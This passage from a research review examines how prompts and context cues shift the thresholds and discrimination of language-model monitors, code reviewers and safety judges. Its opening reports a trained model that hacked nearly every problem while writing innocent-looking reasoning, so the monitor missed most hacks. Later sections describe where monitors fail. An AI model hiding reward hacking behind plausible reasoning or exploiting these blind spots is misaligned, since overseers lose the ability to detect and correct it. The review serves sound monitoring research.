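Training a model against the new monitor gave indirect evidence of how many hacks the monitor catches. In two of three runs, the model mostly stopped hacking. In the third, it hacked on nearly every problem and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. When almost every case is a hack, accuracy is almost the same as the hit rate, so the monitor must have missed most of the hacks by then. The model had learned to write innocent reasoning before giving its negative answer, and the monitor's prompt included an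 explicit instruction to pass reasoning that looked genuine.

In a separate coding task, Anwar and colleagues loosened a monitor's prompt by deleting a criterion that treated the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating. False alarms fell somewhat, and misses rose correspondingly. They trained a different model against each version of the prompt, so the two versions did not judge the same cases, but a higher threshold would produce the same pattern.

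Requiring a different kind of evidence made monitors stricter. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with a good and a bad answer to the same request. One prompt asked only for a verdict, while the other also required the monitor to quote the offending passage whenever it flagged something. On safety violations, the second prompt reduced misses noticeably but raised false alarms sharply. It helped little with reasoning biased by a misleading hint, where there may be no single passage to quote.

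The two prompts use evidence differently. Anwar and colleagues made evidence a condition for flagging, which discourages flags without it. Yang and colleagues asked for a quotation with each flag, and they suspect that this encouraged monitors to over-interpret text that was easy to quote. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not avoid the trade-off either, since it mostly led to fewer misses but substantially more false alarms.

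### Asking a code reviewer to explain and repair

A similar request affects models that review code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether a short program met a written requirement. The simplest prompt asked for yes or no. The fullest also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows the change from the simplest prompt to the fullest on HumanEval, a benchmark for which they had 164 correct programs and 164 buggy ones. A rejection counts as a flag, and d′ and c include the log-linear correction.

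| Reviewer | Buggy programs passed | Correct programs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0% | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.55 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.55 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 5.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.00 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 48.8% | 1.83 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.80 |
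| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 6.1% | 57.3% → 84.1% | 0.76 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.26 |

The threshold fell for every model. The changes in d′ were no larger than about one standard error, and they didn't all have the same sign. GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs but also rejected 77 more correct ones. The prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so being told to explain and repair a fault seems to have been enough to make the models look for one. Asking for an explanation without a repair had less consistent effects. Mistral became more lenient on HumanEval, passing more buggy programs and rejecting fewer correct ones.

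Jin and Chen classified the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half were claims of faulty logic, often without an example of the fault. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, which amounts to a wider definition of a bug.

Some of those complaints may have been right. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and audited the answer key. The original code for checking MBPP, one of the three benchmarks, defined its tests but never ran them. Several programs labelled correct failed stronger tests, and some labelled buggy differed from the correct version only in indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. After an initial audit, Farrag examined the programs that were still labelled correct but that reviewers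 had rejected, and confirmed defects in another 39. A reviewer had named the defect in 29 of them.

With the corrected labels, the fuller prompt raised the rejection of correct programs from 3.7% to 5.9% and lowered the acceptance of buggy ones from 1.0% to 0.8%. The direction is the same as in the original study, but the rise in false alarms is far smaller. The fuller prompt also yields proposed repairs, a benefit that d′ and c don't measure. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their repairs passed the task's tests, so a developer may well accept a few extra false alarms.

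Farrag also showed reviewers the results of running the examples in the requirement. In the initial audited set, this reduced false alarms by 1.5 percentage points and misses by 0.5, which suggests slightly better discrimination. But with the fully corrected labels, the estimated reduction in false alarms was only 0.4 points, and its interval included zero.

### Vulnerable code beside its repair

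MultiVer is an example of an extremely strict code reviewer. Four AI agents inspect a program for security flaws, and the system flags the program if any of them objects. Its developer first reported that it caught 82.7% of vulnerable functions in a benchmark called PyVul, matching a model trained for the task. A revised version of the paper, *Recall Without Discrimination* (Rajan, 2026), tested the same system on 100 vulnerable functions and 102 repaired ones, which form 100 pairs.

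MultiVer flagged 85.0% of the repaired functions. Together with its overall accuracy of 48.5%, this implies a hit rate of about 83%, so d′ is about −0.1 and c about −1. It classified both functions correctly in only 2% of pairs. Flagging every function would have given an F1 of 0.66, slightly higher than MultiVer's 0.61. None of the four agents' flags was significantly associated with the true label, so letting any one of them raise an alarm added hits and false alarms at the same rate. The original test contained only vulnerable code, so it could not measure false alarms.

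This system's verdicts would be no better than chance at any threshold. Of seven models Rajan tried as single reviewers, only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly beat chance. Those two often cited the public record of the vulnerability or its fix, so at least part of their advantage may come from remembering these particular bugs.

Models did better when they compared the two versions of a function directly. Three Claude 5.5 models picked the vulnerable version 89% to 96% of the time. But always picking the shorter version would have been right 82% of the time, and four older models did not beat that rule.

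### A new prompt or a new model

The two code-review studies allow a rough comparison between rewriting the prompt and replacing the model. Farrag also scored the newer models against the original labels, so the first four rows below use the same programs and labels. The error rates are averages over models and benchmarks, so d′ and c are approximate.

| Reviewers and labels | Prompt | Buggy passed | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
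|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five, original labels | Verdict only | 11.5% | 41.9% | 1.40 | −0.50 |
| Jin and Chen's five, original labels | Explain and fix | 7.9% | 60.7% | 1.14 | −0.84 |
| Farrag's six, original labels | Verdict only | 6.8% | 14.9% | 2.53 | −0.23 |
| Farrag's six, original labels | Explain and fix | 5.6% | 20.3% | 2.42 | −0.38 |
| Farrag's six, corrected labels | Verdict only | 1.0% | 3.7% | 4.11 | −0.27 |
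| Farrag's six, corrected labels | Explain and fix | 0.8% | 5.9% | 3.97 | −0.42 |

With the original labels, the newer models raised d′ by more than 1, while the fuller prompt lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. The groups of models differ in more than capability, because Farrag used different sampling settings and ran some models at high reasoning effort. Correcting the labels raised the measured d′ by another 1.6, although the reviewers were unchanged. That increase is probably overstated, because the search for faulty labels concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected, so it mostly removed false alarms.

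The advantage of the better model is less certain in Kezendirane's test of cheating. With v5, the 95% intervals for AUC overlap, running from 0.66 to 0.93 for Gemini and from 0.53 to 0.77 for Llama. It is clearer that Gemini was steadier, since it flagged between one and three of the 35 honest failures across both prompts and both kinds of evidence, while Llama flagged between none and 20. Kezendirane concludes that a more capable monitor helped more than further rewriting, at least in this environment. The test used one artificial task and compared two small models with one better one, and the models also differ in training and design. It doesn't show how much a new prompt would change the discrimination of today's strongest models.

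An operator may not need a language model to catch a known trick. In Kezendirane's test, a program with two rules that closely follow the definitions behind the labels caught all 14 exploits, with one false alarm among the 35 honest failures. But it caught none of the scope padding, which neither rule was written to detect. Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies can also beat LLM judges at detecting when agents falsely claim to have finished a task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), these classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human review.

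## Do cues that merely suggest caution have the same effect?

A monitor's prompt usually contains more than instructions. It may include the worker's account of how it checked its answer, the monitor's own earlier verdicts, or a remark about what the verdicts are for. None of this tells the monitor to be strict or lenient, but any of it could suggest how suspicious to be. Experiments on such cues are often more informative about discrimination than experiments on explicit instructions, because more of the cue experiments measured both hits and false alarms.

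### A longer account of the checking

An AI agent's answer often comes with a description of the steps the agent claims to have taken, and a confident description might lead a monitor to approve bad work. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this with five language models as overseers and 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In each task, a user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria, such as a low price, good food and good service, and an assistant recommends one. The recommendation either meets every criterion or fails exactly one. The overseer sees the candidate restaurants and some review excerpts, which always include the one that reveals any violation.

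The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the account that came with them. Some recommendations had no account, and others had a four-step summary or a longer walkthrough with a statement that each criterion was satisfied. The longest version also included a statement that one criterion had been re-examined. For a bad recommendation, this was the criterion it failed to meet. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. The table shows how often three of the overseers rejected correct recommendations.

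| Overseer | Unlabelled excerpts, no account → longest | Labelled excerpts, no account → longest |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Overall, the overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they saw. But they rejected more of the correct ones, and each additional level of detail in the account raised the odds of a false alarm by about 44%. The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. With unlabelled excerpts, their false alarm rates rose by 8 and 11 points, which is within the experiment's uncertainty.

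The length of the account doesn't explain the whole effect, because false alarms rose most between the summary and the walkthrough, then levelled off even though the last version was longer still.

The overseers' stated reasons explain part of it. Without labels, the overseer complained in about 60% of false alarms that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Labels eliminated that complaint and cut false alarms from 592 to 342, out of about 1,140 verdicts on correct recommendations in each condition. The prompt had told the overseers to verify claims against the evidence, so an overseer that rejected what it could not verify was arguably following its instructions. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it, in effect using a wider definition of a bad recommendation.

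### What a perfect hit rate hides

*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that the accounts moved the threshold but did not change discrimination. With unlabelled excerpts and results pooled over the five overseers, c fell from −0.94 with no account to −1.58 with the longest, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The shift in c is clear, but the change in d′ is harder to interpret because the overseers caught all 285 bad recommendations with the longest account, and d′ for a perfect hit rate depends partly on the number of cases.

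The problem is clearer in the results for single overseers. The published c and false-alarm rates for qwen3-next-80b imply that it caught all 57 bad recommendations both with no account and with the longest one. Its hit rate could not rise, so every extra false alarm lowered its d′, which fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. This fall is not good evidence that it discriminated less well, because the hit rate can hardly distinguish an able overseer from a useless one. An overseer that kept a d′ of 2.2 while rejecting 96% of correct recommendations would be expected to catch all 57 bad ones, but one that rejected 96% of all recommendations at random would still catch all 57 about one time in eight.

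The overseers named the criterion that was violated in 98% of their catches, and did so about equally often with every kind of account. This is better evidence that they could still discriminate. So the accounts did not make them overlook an obvious fault. An account might still hide a subtle one, but this experiment did not test that.

### An earlier audit and repair

Mazaheri and Mazaheri found a cue with the opposite effect. In their main experiment, a model checks the solution to one math problem and then writes a corrected solution. With that exchange still in its context, it checks the solution to a different problem. The request for this second check is character-for-character identical to the one a model with no earlier exchange receives.

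Any earlier text might affect a verdict, so comparing the audit and repair with an empty context would not show that the audit mattered. The researchers therefore also used a filler exchange, in which the model restates a problem in its own words without solving it. The filler matched the length of the audit it replaced and didn't mention errors, checking or repair. Compared with the filler, the audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. The filler alone made no clear difference to two of the models and raised Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate by 1.6 points.

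The faulty solutions let us calculate d′ and c. The table uses the first wording and compares an empty context with an audit and repair.

| Model | Faulty solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

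Hits and false alarms both fell, as they do when a threshold rises. The small increases in d′ are part of the upward trend that kept Mazaheri and Mazaheri from ruling out an improvement in discrimination.

They came closer to ruling out a change in discrimination when they switched on reasoning for the two Qwen models. Both models then had a much lower baseline false-alarm rate. Compared with the filler, the audit and repair lowered that rate by a further 1.3 and 1.1 points, or about a fifth, which is similar to the proportional drop without reasoning. Compared with an empty context, c rose by 0.09 and 0.06, while d′ changed by −0.005 and +0.007. The 95% intervals for the changes in d′ stayed between −0.08 and +0.09, well within a margin of 0.2, so any change in discrimination was too small to matter much to an operator. This is unusually direct evidence that a cue moved only the threshold,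 although it covers just two related models and one wording.

The extra leniency was probably an improvement for Ministral. One of the researchers examined 50 of its false alarms from the empty context and judged 41 to be wrong. Eight were defensible by a stricter standard, and one was probably an error in the answer key.

### Why earlier verdicts can push either way

An operator could not easily have predicted that an earlier audit makes a model more lenient. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts in the same conversation. When most of the earlier verdicts went one way, the next one moved about five percentage points in that direction. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. Even an evenly mixed history pushed the models towards "no", which in these tasks means a flag.

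Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that, on Ministral, an earlier audit that found and repaired a real error lowered false alarms by 4 to 6 points more than an ordinary audit and repair did. If models simply continued in the tone of the conversation, finding an error should have made Ministral stricter instead. Ministral was the only model on which they could test this cleanly.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Temkit's models saw a series of bare verdicts, while Mazaheri and Mazaheri's saw one detailed audit and a repair. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri removed parts of the exchange, they found that the error report had the largest effect on Ministral, but the content of the repair mattered more for the Qwen models. One of the two Gemma models that had not responded to explicit framing became slightly stricter after an audit and repair. Temkit's experiment measured shifts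 in verdicts but not d′, so it can't show whether a long history also affects discrimination.

### A stated base rate

Some context gives a monitor direct information about how often to flag. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The models were six base models, trained only to continue text, and the assistants their developers made by training them further. If we treat an AI text as the case to flag, a higher stated share should lower the threshold.

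Probability theory gives the size of the shift for an ideal judge. The odds that a text is by an AI are the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more likely the text would be if an AI had written it. Only the first factor depends on the base rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 20% to 80% adds the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The odds of "AI" therefore become 16 times higher for every text, so the texts stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change.

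The sentence's effect varied widely across the real models. It multiplied the odds by about 1.2 to 4 in the base models and by about 40 to 56,000 in five of the six assistants. The effect also depended on the wording. For the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B, the shift in log odds fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

Laubrock scored each text by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, then calculated d′ from the AUC of these scores and c from the answers. The 72 comparisons covered 12 models, three collections of texts and both orders of the answer options. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c in 48 of them, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so c could not move. On average, c changed by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14.

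The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, and some of the 0.14 is sampling noise. But the confidence interval excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about four. The stated base rate therefore improved discrimination in some cases and worsened it in others. One possible reason is that the assistants, unlike an ideal judge, did not shift every text by the same amount. For some assistants the shift varied greatly between texts, which can change how the texts are ranked.

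The order of the answer options, which carries no information, had a similar effect. Swapping "human or AI" for "AI or human" changed c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. The base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of a set of short chat messages as AI-written with one order and none with the other.

These models were poor at the task, which limits what we can conclude from the results about a working monitor. Before Laubrock added the base-rate sentence, d′ ranged from about −1 to 1.6 and was often close to zero. A negative d′ means the model tended to judge the AI texts as more human than the human ones. A monitor near chance has little discrimination to lose, so the same test might show a larger or more consistent change on a task the models do well.

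### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

Operators sometimes tell a judge why its work matters, hoping it will take more care. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three judges that labelled chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. The baseline prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other prompts added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently removed from use, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

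Gupta and colleagues expected the threats of retraining and removal to make the judges lenient and the prospect of wide deployment to make them strict. On average, all three made the judges slightly more lenient. They report leniency in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, prompt, benchmark and type of response, but this count includes combinations in which nothing changed. In their published rates, judges flagged responses less often in 46 combinations, equally often in 10 and more often in 16.

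They did not calculate d′ or c, but both can be calculated from their rates. The next table shows changes from the baseline prompt, averaged over two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. Harmful responses, including subtly harmful ones, count as bad cases, and correct answers and refusals count as good cases.

| Judge | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | c +0.07, d′ +0.02 | c +0.06, d′ +0.03 | c +0.05, d′ +0.01 |
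| DeepSeek-R1-32B | c +0.13, d′ +0.07 | c +0.05, d′ −0.06 | c −0.03, d′ −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | c +0.12, d′ +0.06 | c +0.07, d′ +0.09 | c +0.08, d′ −0.05 |

The threshold rose slightly in eight of the nine comparisons. d′ rose in some comparisons and fell in others. Each change in d′ has a standard error of about 0.15 if we treat the prompts as separate samples, which somewhat overstates the uncertainty. We see no sign of a consistent change in discrimination, but we can't rule out a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′.

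The study's most striking result did not hold on a second dataset. When DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to wide deployment, it flagged 23.3% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses, down from 33.1%. On the same type of response from WildGuard, the same statement raised the share it flagged from 34.9% to 37.2%.

The experiment also lacks a filler control, which would add neutral text to the prompt instead of stakes. The text that introduced the stakes was longer than the baseline prompt and mentioned AI safety monitoring, a safety audit or safety scores, so its length or these mentions may have caused the shift, rather than the stakes. The experiment tested only one wording for each kind of stakes.

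Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that the bias can't be detected by reading the reasoning. A count of zero is surprising because their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should occasionally appear in discussions of harmful requests. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

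### The four cues on one scale

Because c has the same unit in every experiment, it allows a rough comparison of the cues. A negative change means the monitor became stricter.

| Cue | Typical change in c | Change in d′ | Was a small change in d′ ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest account of the checking, unlabelled excerpts | −0.64 pooled | +0.26 pooled | No, because hits were near 100% |
| Earlier audit and repair, no reasoning | +0.06 to +0.16 | +0.03 to +0.09 | No |
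| Earlier audit and repair, with reasoning | +0.06 to +0.09 | −0.005 to +0.007 | Yes, for two models and one wording |
| Stated share of AI texts, 20% → 80% | −1.19 on average | 0.14 on average, in either direction | No, some changes were real |
| Stakes of the verdict | +0.07 on average | −0.12 to +0.09 | No |

The differences in size matter in practice. For the monitor with 841 hits and 159 false alarms per thousand, the average effect of the stakes would remove 17 hits and 17 false alarms. A shift as large as the stated base rate produced would raise it to 986 hits and 575 false alarms. It makes sense that the base rate had the largest effect, because it is the only one of these cues that gives information about how often a flag is likely to be right.

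It is also the only one whose direction an operator could have confidently predicted. A reassuring description of the checking made monitors stricter, and a warning about a "critical safety audit" made them slightly more lenient. A prompt's tone is therefore a poor predictor of how it will change the threshold.

Some of the differences between the cues may be differences between models, since no two of these four studies tested the same model. A model that resists one cue can also respond to another. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly reacted to the longer accounts in *Beyond Accuracy*, but its verdicts drifted towards its earlier ones in Temkit's experiment.

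### Cues that lower discrimination

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested the prospect of a repair in place of the experience of one. They added one sentence to the prompt, for example telling the model that it would later have to correct the solution it was checking. In the Qwen models, several versions of this sentence changed d′ significantly, and all 13 significant changes were decreases. Ministral showed one significant change, an increase. So a sentence that an operator might add just to describe the workflow can lower some monitors' discrimination.

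The models did not seem to be avoiding work. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about three points higher when it would have to repair a solution only if it reported an error than when it would have to repair the solution either way. If it had been avoiding repairs, it would have reported fewer errors in the first case.

A cue can also change which evidence a judge uses. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some conditions also a line from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old document as "in force".

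| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the faulty record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or presenting the record as an unverified note, brought back most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms, in which the judges treated a document as replaced when a newer one had only updated it. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the texts again and repeat the mistakes they make when they do so. Trusting the record is a reasonable policy in general, since the judges caught nearly every outdated citation when the record was correct. It fails in the cases that are missing from the record, which are the ones for which an operator most needs a judge.

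The clearest loss of discrimination comes from a cue about who did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write repairs for real software and then rate whether the repairs were correct. When a repair was presented in a new conversation as supplied by the user, the ratings separated working repairs from failing ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the repair in the same conversation, just after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in a single reply. Under the equal-width model, these AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

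The models became more lenient overall, but they raised their ratings of failing repairs more than those of working ones, so the ratings of the two groups overlapped more. The ceiling of the ten-point scale may explain some of this. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

The bias came from the position of the work in the conversation, and position had the most effect when the model really was the author. Telling a model that it had written the work did not produce the bias by itself. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias shrank or disappeared when models rated work by people or other models. A monitor tested on stored examples may therefore discriminate much less well than the test suggested when it reviews work it wrote earlier in the same conversation.

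## When does an instruction improve discrimination?

Some instructions do improve discrimination, which is the strongest argument against the view that instructions only move the threshold. The well-supported gains mostly come from instructions that give a monitor information or a procedure, such as a list of facts to look up. Gains have also appeared when monitors were told to be more suspicious, but other explanations fit those gains at least as well.

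### Warnings and examples before a credibility rating

Kanaan and colleagues, who tested warnings about false notices, also measured discrimination and threshold separately. They had three models rate the credibility of 500 texts on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the texts restated guidance from public agencies, and the other half were narratives that language models had written after being told to mislead.

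Before rating, each model read one of several messages. The simplest were a warning about false claims without examples and a general call for scepticism. Others added examples to the warning, either claims that fact-checkers had debunked or narratives like those in the test. The control was an unrelated message.

The table shows the AUC under each message and the change in c from the no-message baseline. A negative change means the model more readily treated texts as not credible. Kanaan and colleagues count a shift towards scepticism as positive, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.

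| Message | Gemma-2-27B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Warning | 0.816, c −0.09 | 0.713, c −0.14 | 0.750, c −0.35 |
| Call for scepticism | 0.789, c 0.00 | 0.672, c +0.04 | 0.821, c −1.36 |
| Warning and debunked claims | 0.827, c +0.02 | 0.675, c +0.28 | 0.707, c −0.04 |
| Warning and generated narratives | 0.683, c −0.12 | 0.674, c −0.31 | 0.759, c −0.38 |
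| Unrelated message | 0.679, c −0.14 | 0.671, c −0.28 | 0.710, c −0.37 |

On LLaMA and GPT-OSS, a typical message moved c by about 0.3 and changed AUC by less than 0.04. The unrelated message moved c about as much as the others did, so adding any text before the question may account for much of the shift.

The exceptions include the call for scepticism, which raised GPT-OSS's AUC by 0.094, and the bare warning, which raised Gemma's by 0.061. Adding generated narratives to the warning left Gemma's AUC 0.072 below the baseline, but the unrelated message lowered it by just as much, so the narratives themselves may not have caused the drop.

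Kanaan and colleagues call a change significant if the interval around the new AUC excludes the baseline estimate. They advise caution about borderline cases, because this method ignores the uncertainty in the baseline. If we treat the conditions as separate samples, the gain from scepticism is about three standard errors and the gain from the warning about two. With six messages and three models, chance could easily produce a gain of two standard errors.

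A ceiling effect could also explain the scepticism result. Without a message, GPT-OSS gave the agency texts an average of 6.43 out of 7 and the generated ones 5.80, which left little room at the top of the scale. The call for scepticism lowered these averages to 5.82 and 4.45, which may have revealed differences that the ceiling had hidden. A ceiling can't explain Gemma's gain, because the warning slightly raised its ratings of the agency texts while lowering those of the generated ones.

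But both gains in AUC mean only that a model better separated official guidance from machine-written reports. They don't show that it got better at detecting misinformation, because the reports were mostly accurate. Two annotators checked 150 of them and judged 114 to be true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

### False notices and the actions that follow

The same researchers also wrote 196 deliberately false notices, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. A warning and two messages with examples each raised the AUC of the credibility ratings for all five models tested, by 0.02 to 0.20. All 15 gains were significant, so neither chance nor a simple threshold shift explains them well.

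The warning was informative because it named urgent deadlines, account verification and fee payments as common signs of fraud. Naming these signs may have worked partly because of how the researchers built the notices. In one pair they published from their training data, the false notice threatens students with losing financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m., while the genuine one announces that registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model that distrusted every urgent message would tell these two apart, but it would also distrust a genuine notice about an urgent deadline.

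The better ratings did not lead to more selective actions. The next table counts declining a request as a flag and compares the results without a message to the results with the warning. A fifth model, Qwen3-14B, carried out almost every request in both conditions.

| Model | False notices not acted on | Genuine requests not carried out | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 71% → 93% | 11% → 52% | 1.78 → 1.43 | 0.34 → −0.76 |
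| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25% → 47% | 4% → 22% | 1.08 → 0.70 | 1.21 → 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 28% → 48% | 1% → 8% | 1.74 → 1.35 | 1.45 → 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% → 21% | 1% → 3% | 1.37 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.34 |

The warning made all four models more likely to decline, and d′ fell for each. Each drop was at most about 1.6 standard errors, and a threshold shift alone could produce these drops if the z-ROC slope is below 1. So the warning may not have harmed discrimination, but these actions give no evidence that it helped.

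Adding a question about credibility before the request looks more promising. Kanaan and colleagues also tested LLaMA and Gemma-2-9B on 204 real scams and false claims, with and without this question. LLaMA avoided the harmful action in 7.8% of cases without the question and 22.5% with it. It carried out 97.5% of genuine requests either way, so its d′ rose from about 0.54 to 1.20. Gemma's rose from 0.44 to 0.84, also with no extra false alarms. These figures come from single runs, and LLaMA's gain is only about two standard errors. Still, if a threshold shift alone explained LLaMA's extra hits, its false alarms should have risen from 2.5% to about 10%.

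### Checks that fit the task

Operators often put information into a judge's prompt as a rubric, a written list of things to check. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on security reports about 12 invented cloud systems. They planted a flaw in 48 reports and left 24 correct. The judge read each report alongside an inventory of the system, and a report had to pass every check.

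The judge caught 52% of the flawed reports with two hand-written checks, 74% with four, and all of them with six. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports each time. With the log-linear correction, d′ rose from about 1.6 to 2.2 and then 3.9. A threshold shift can't explain more hits at a constant false-alarm rate, so discrimination improved.

It is also specific to these flaws, because the person who wrote the checks knew what the researchers had planted. An operator can write similar checks for expected faults, but unexpected ones need a more general check. Asgari and colleagues showed a model labelled reports and had it revise another rubric. The model added a question about whether the report covered every other real weakness in the inventory. With that question, the judge caught every report that omitted a risk the original rubric's author had not anticipated. When models later reviewed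 the rubric without labels, they deleted the question as vague, and the catch rate fell to between 8% and 25%.

Generic checks helped discrimination much less. On summaries of conversations, ten checks raised the catch rate from 76.0% to 83.6% but raised the false alarm rate from 8.9% to 23.3%, so d′ fell from 2.05 to 1.71. On answers based on source documents, three generic checks raised d′ from 2.04 to 2.19, while ten lowered it to 1.42. Some of the ten forbade inferences that the human annotators had accepted, so the rubric changed what counted as a fault.

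Letting a model elaborate the rubric carries the same risk. Rubrics that a model wrote from the inventories alone failed more than 90% of correct security reports, mostly because they required content that the task did not. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judges' agreement with people rose by 3% to 4% when the criteria included concrete examples but fell by 15% to 20% when a model expanded the criteria automatically. Agreement can change with the threshold, so these figures don't isolate discrimination. Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

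Worked examples can also produce what looks like a large improvement. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether medical chatbots had left out important information. They then added examples graded by clinicians, a four-step procedure and a directive to search for omissions. On one dataset, the share of incomplete answers caught by the judge Llama 3.3-70B rose from 4% to 47%, and its F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.61.

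Its AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63, but this is probably another ceiling effect. Before the change, the judge had given almost every answer a passing score on a three-point scale, so its scores could hardly distinguish one answer from another. The published precision and recall imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 1% to 28% and d′ fell from roughly 0.7 to 0.5. For GPT-5 Mini, the strongest judge, AUC on the same dataset fell by 0.04 with one rubric and 0.06 with another. Across all 12 comparisons, the examples and the directive raised AUC by an average of only 0.02.

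*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) reports a higher AUC when judges received a rubric written for each medical question. Without a rubric, the judges often gave a good answer and a slightly damaged copy of it the same score, so finer scoring may account for part of this gain as well.

### Replacing an open question with a list of lookups

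The clearest improvement comes from a study of omissions in medical notes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and a judge compares the note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one fact at a time from notes they had checked against the transcript. They measured how often a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5.

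Asking for completeness in general terms mostly moved the threshold. On a separate set of medical texts with planted errors, adding a general request for completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. AUC differed by 0.01 with and without the request, and detection at a 10% false-alarm rate was identical.

One change of wording raised detection without raising false alarms. A judge already in commercial use was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting this instruction did not help, but replacing it with one to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% after the deletion, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. This gain comes from correcting the definition of a fault, and the judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

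Fox and colleagues suspected that judges miss omissions because there is no text to point to, so they had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. The table compares this method with other changes on the same 131 pairs.

| What the judge did | Score for omissions |
|---|---|
| Rated the whole note | 0.570 |
| Rated the whole note with a list of facts | 0.634 |
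| Rated the whole note after long reasoning | 0.670 |
| Rated the whole note with the list and long reasoning | 0.699 |
| Gave a separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

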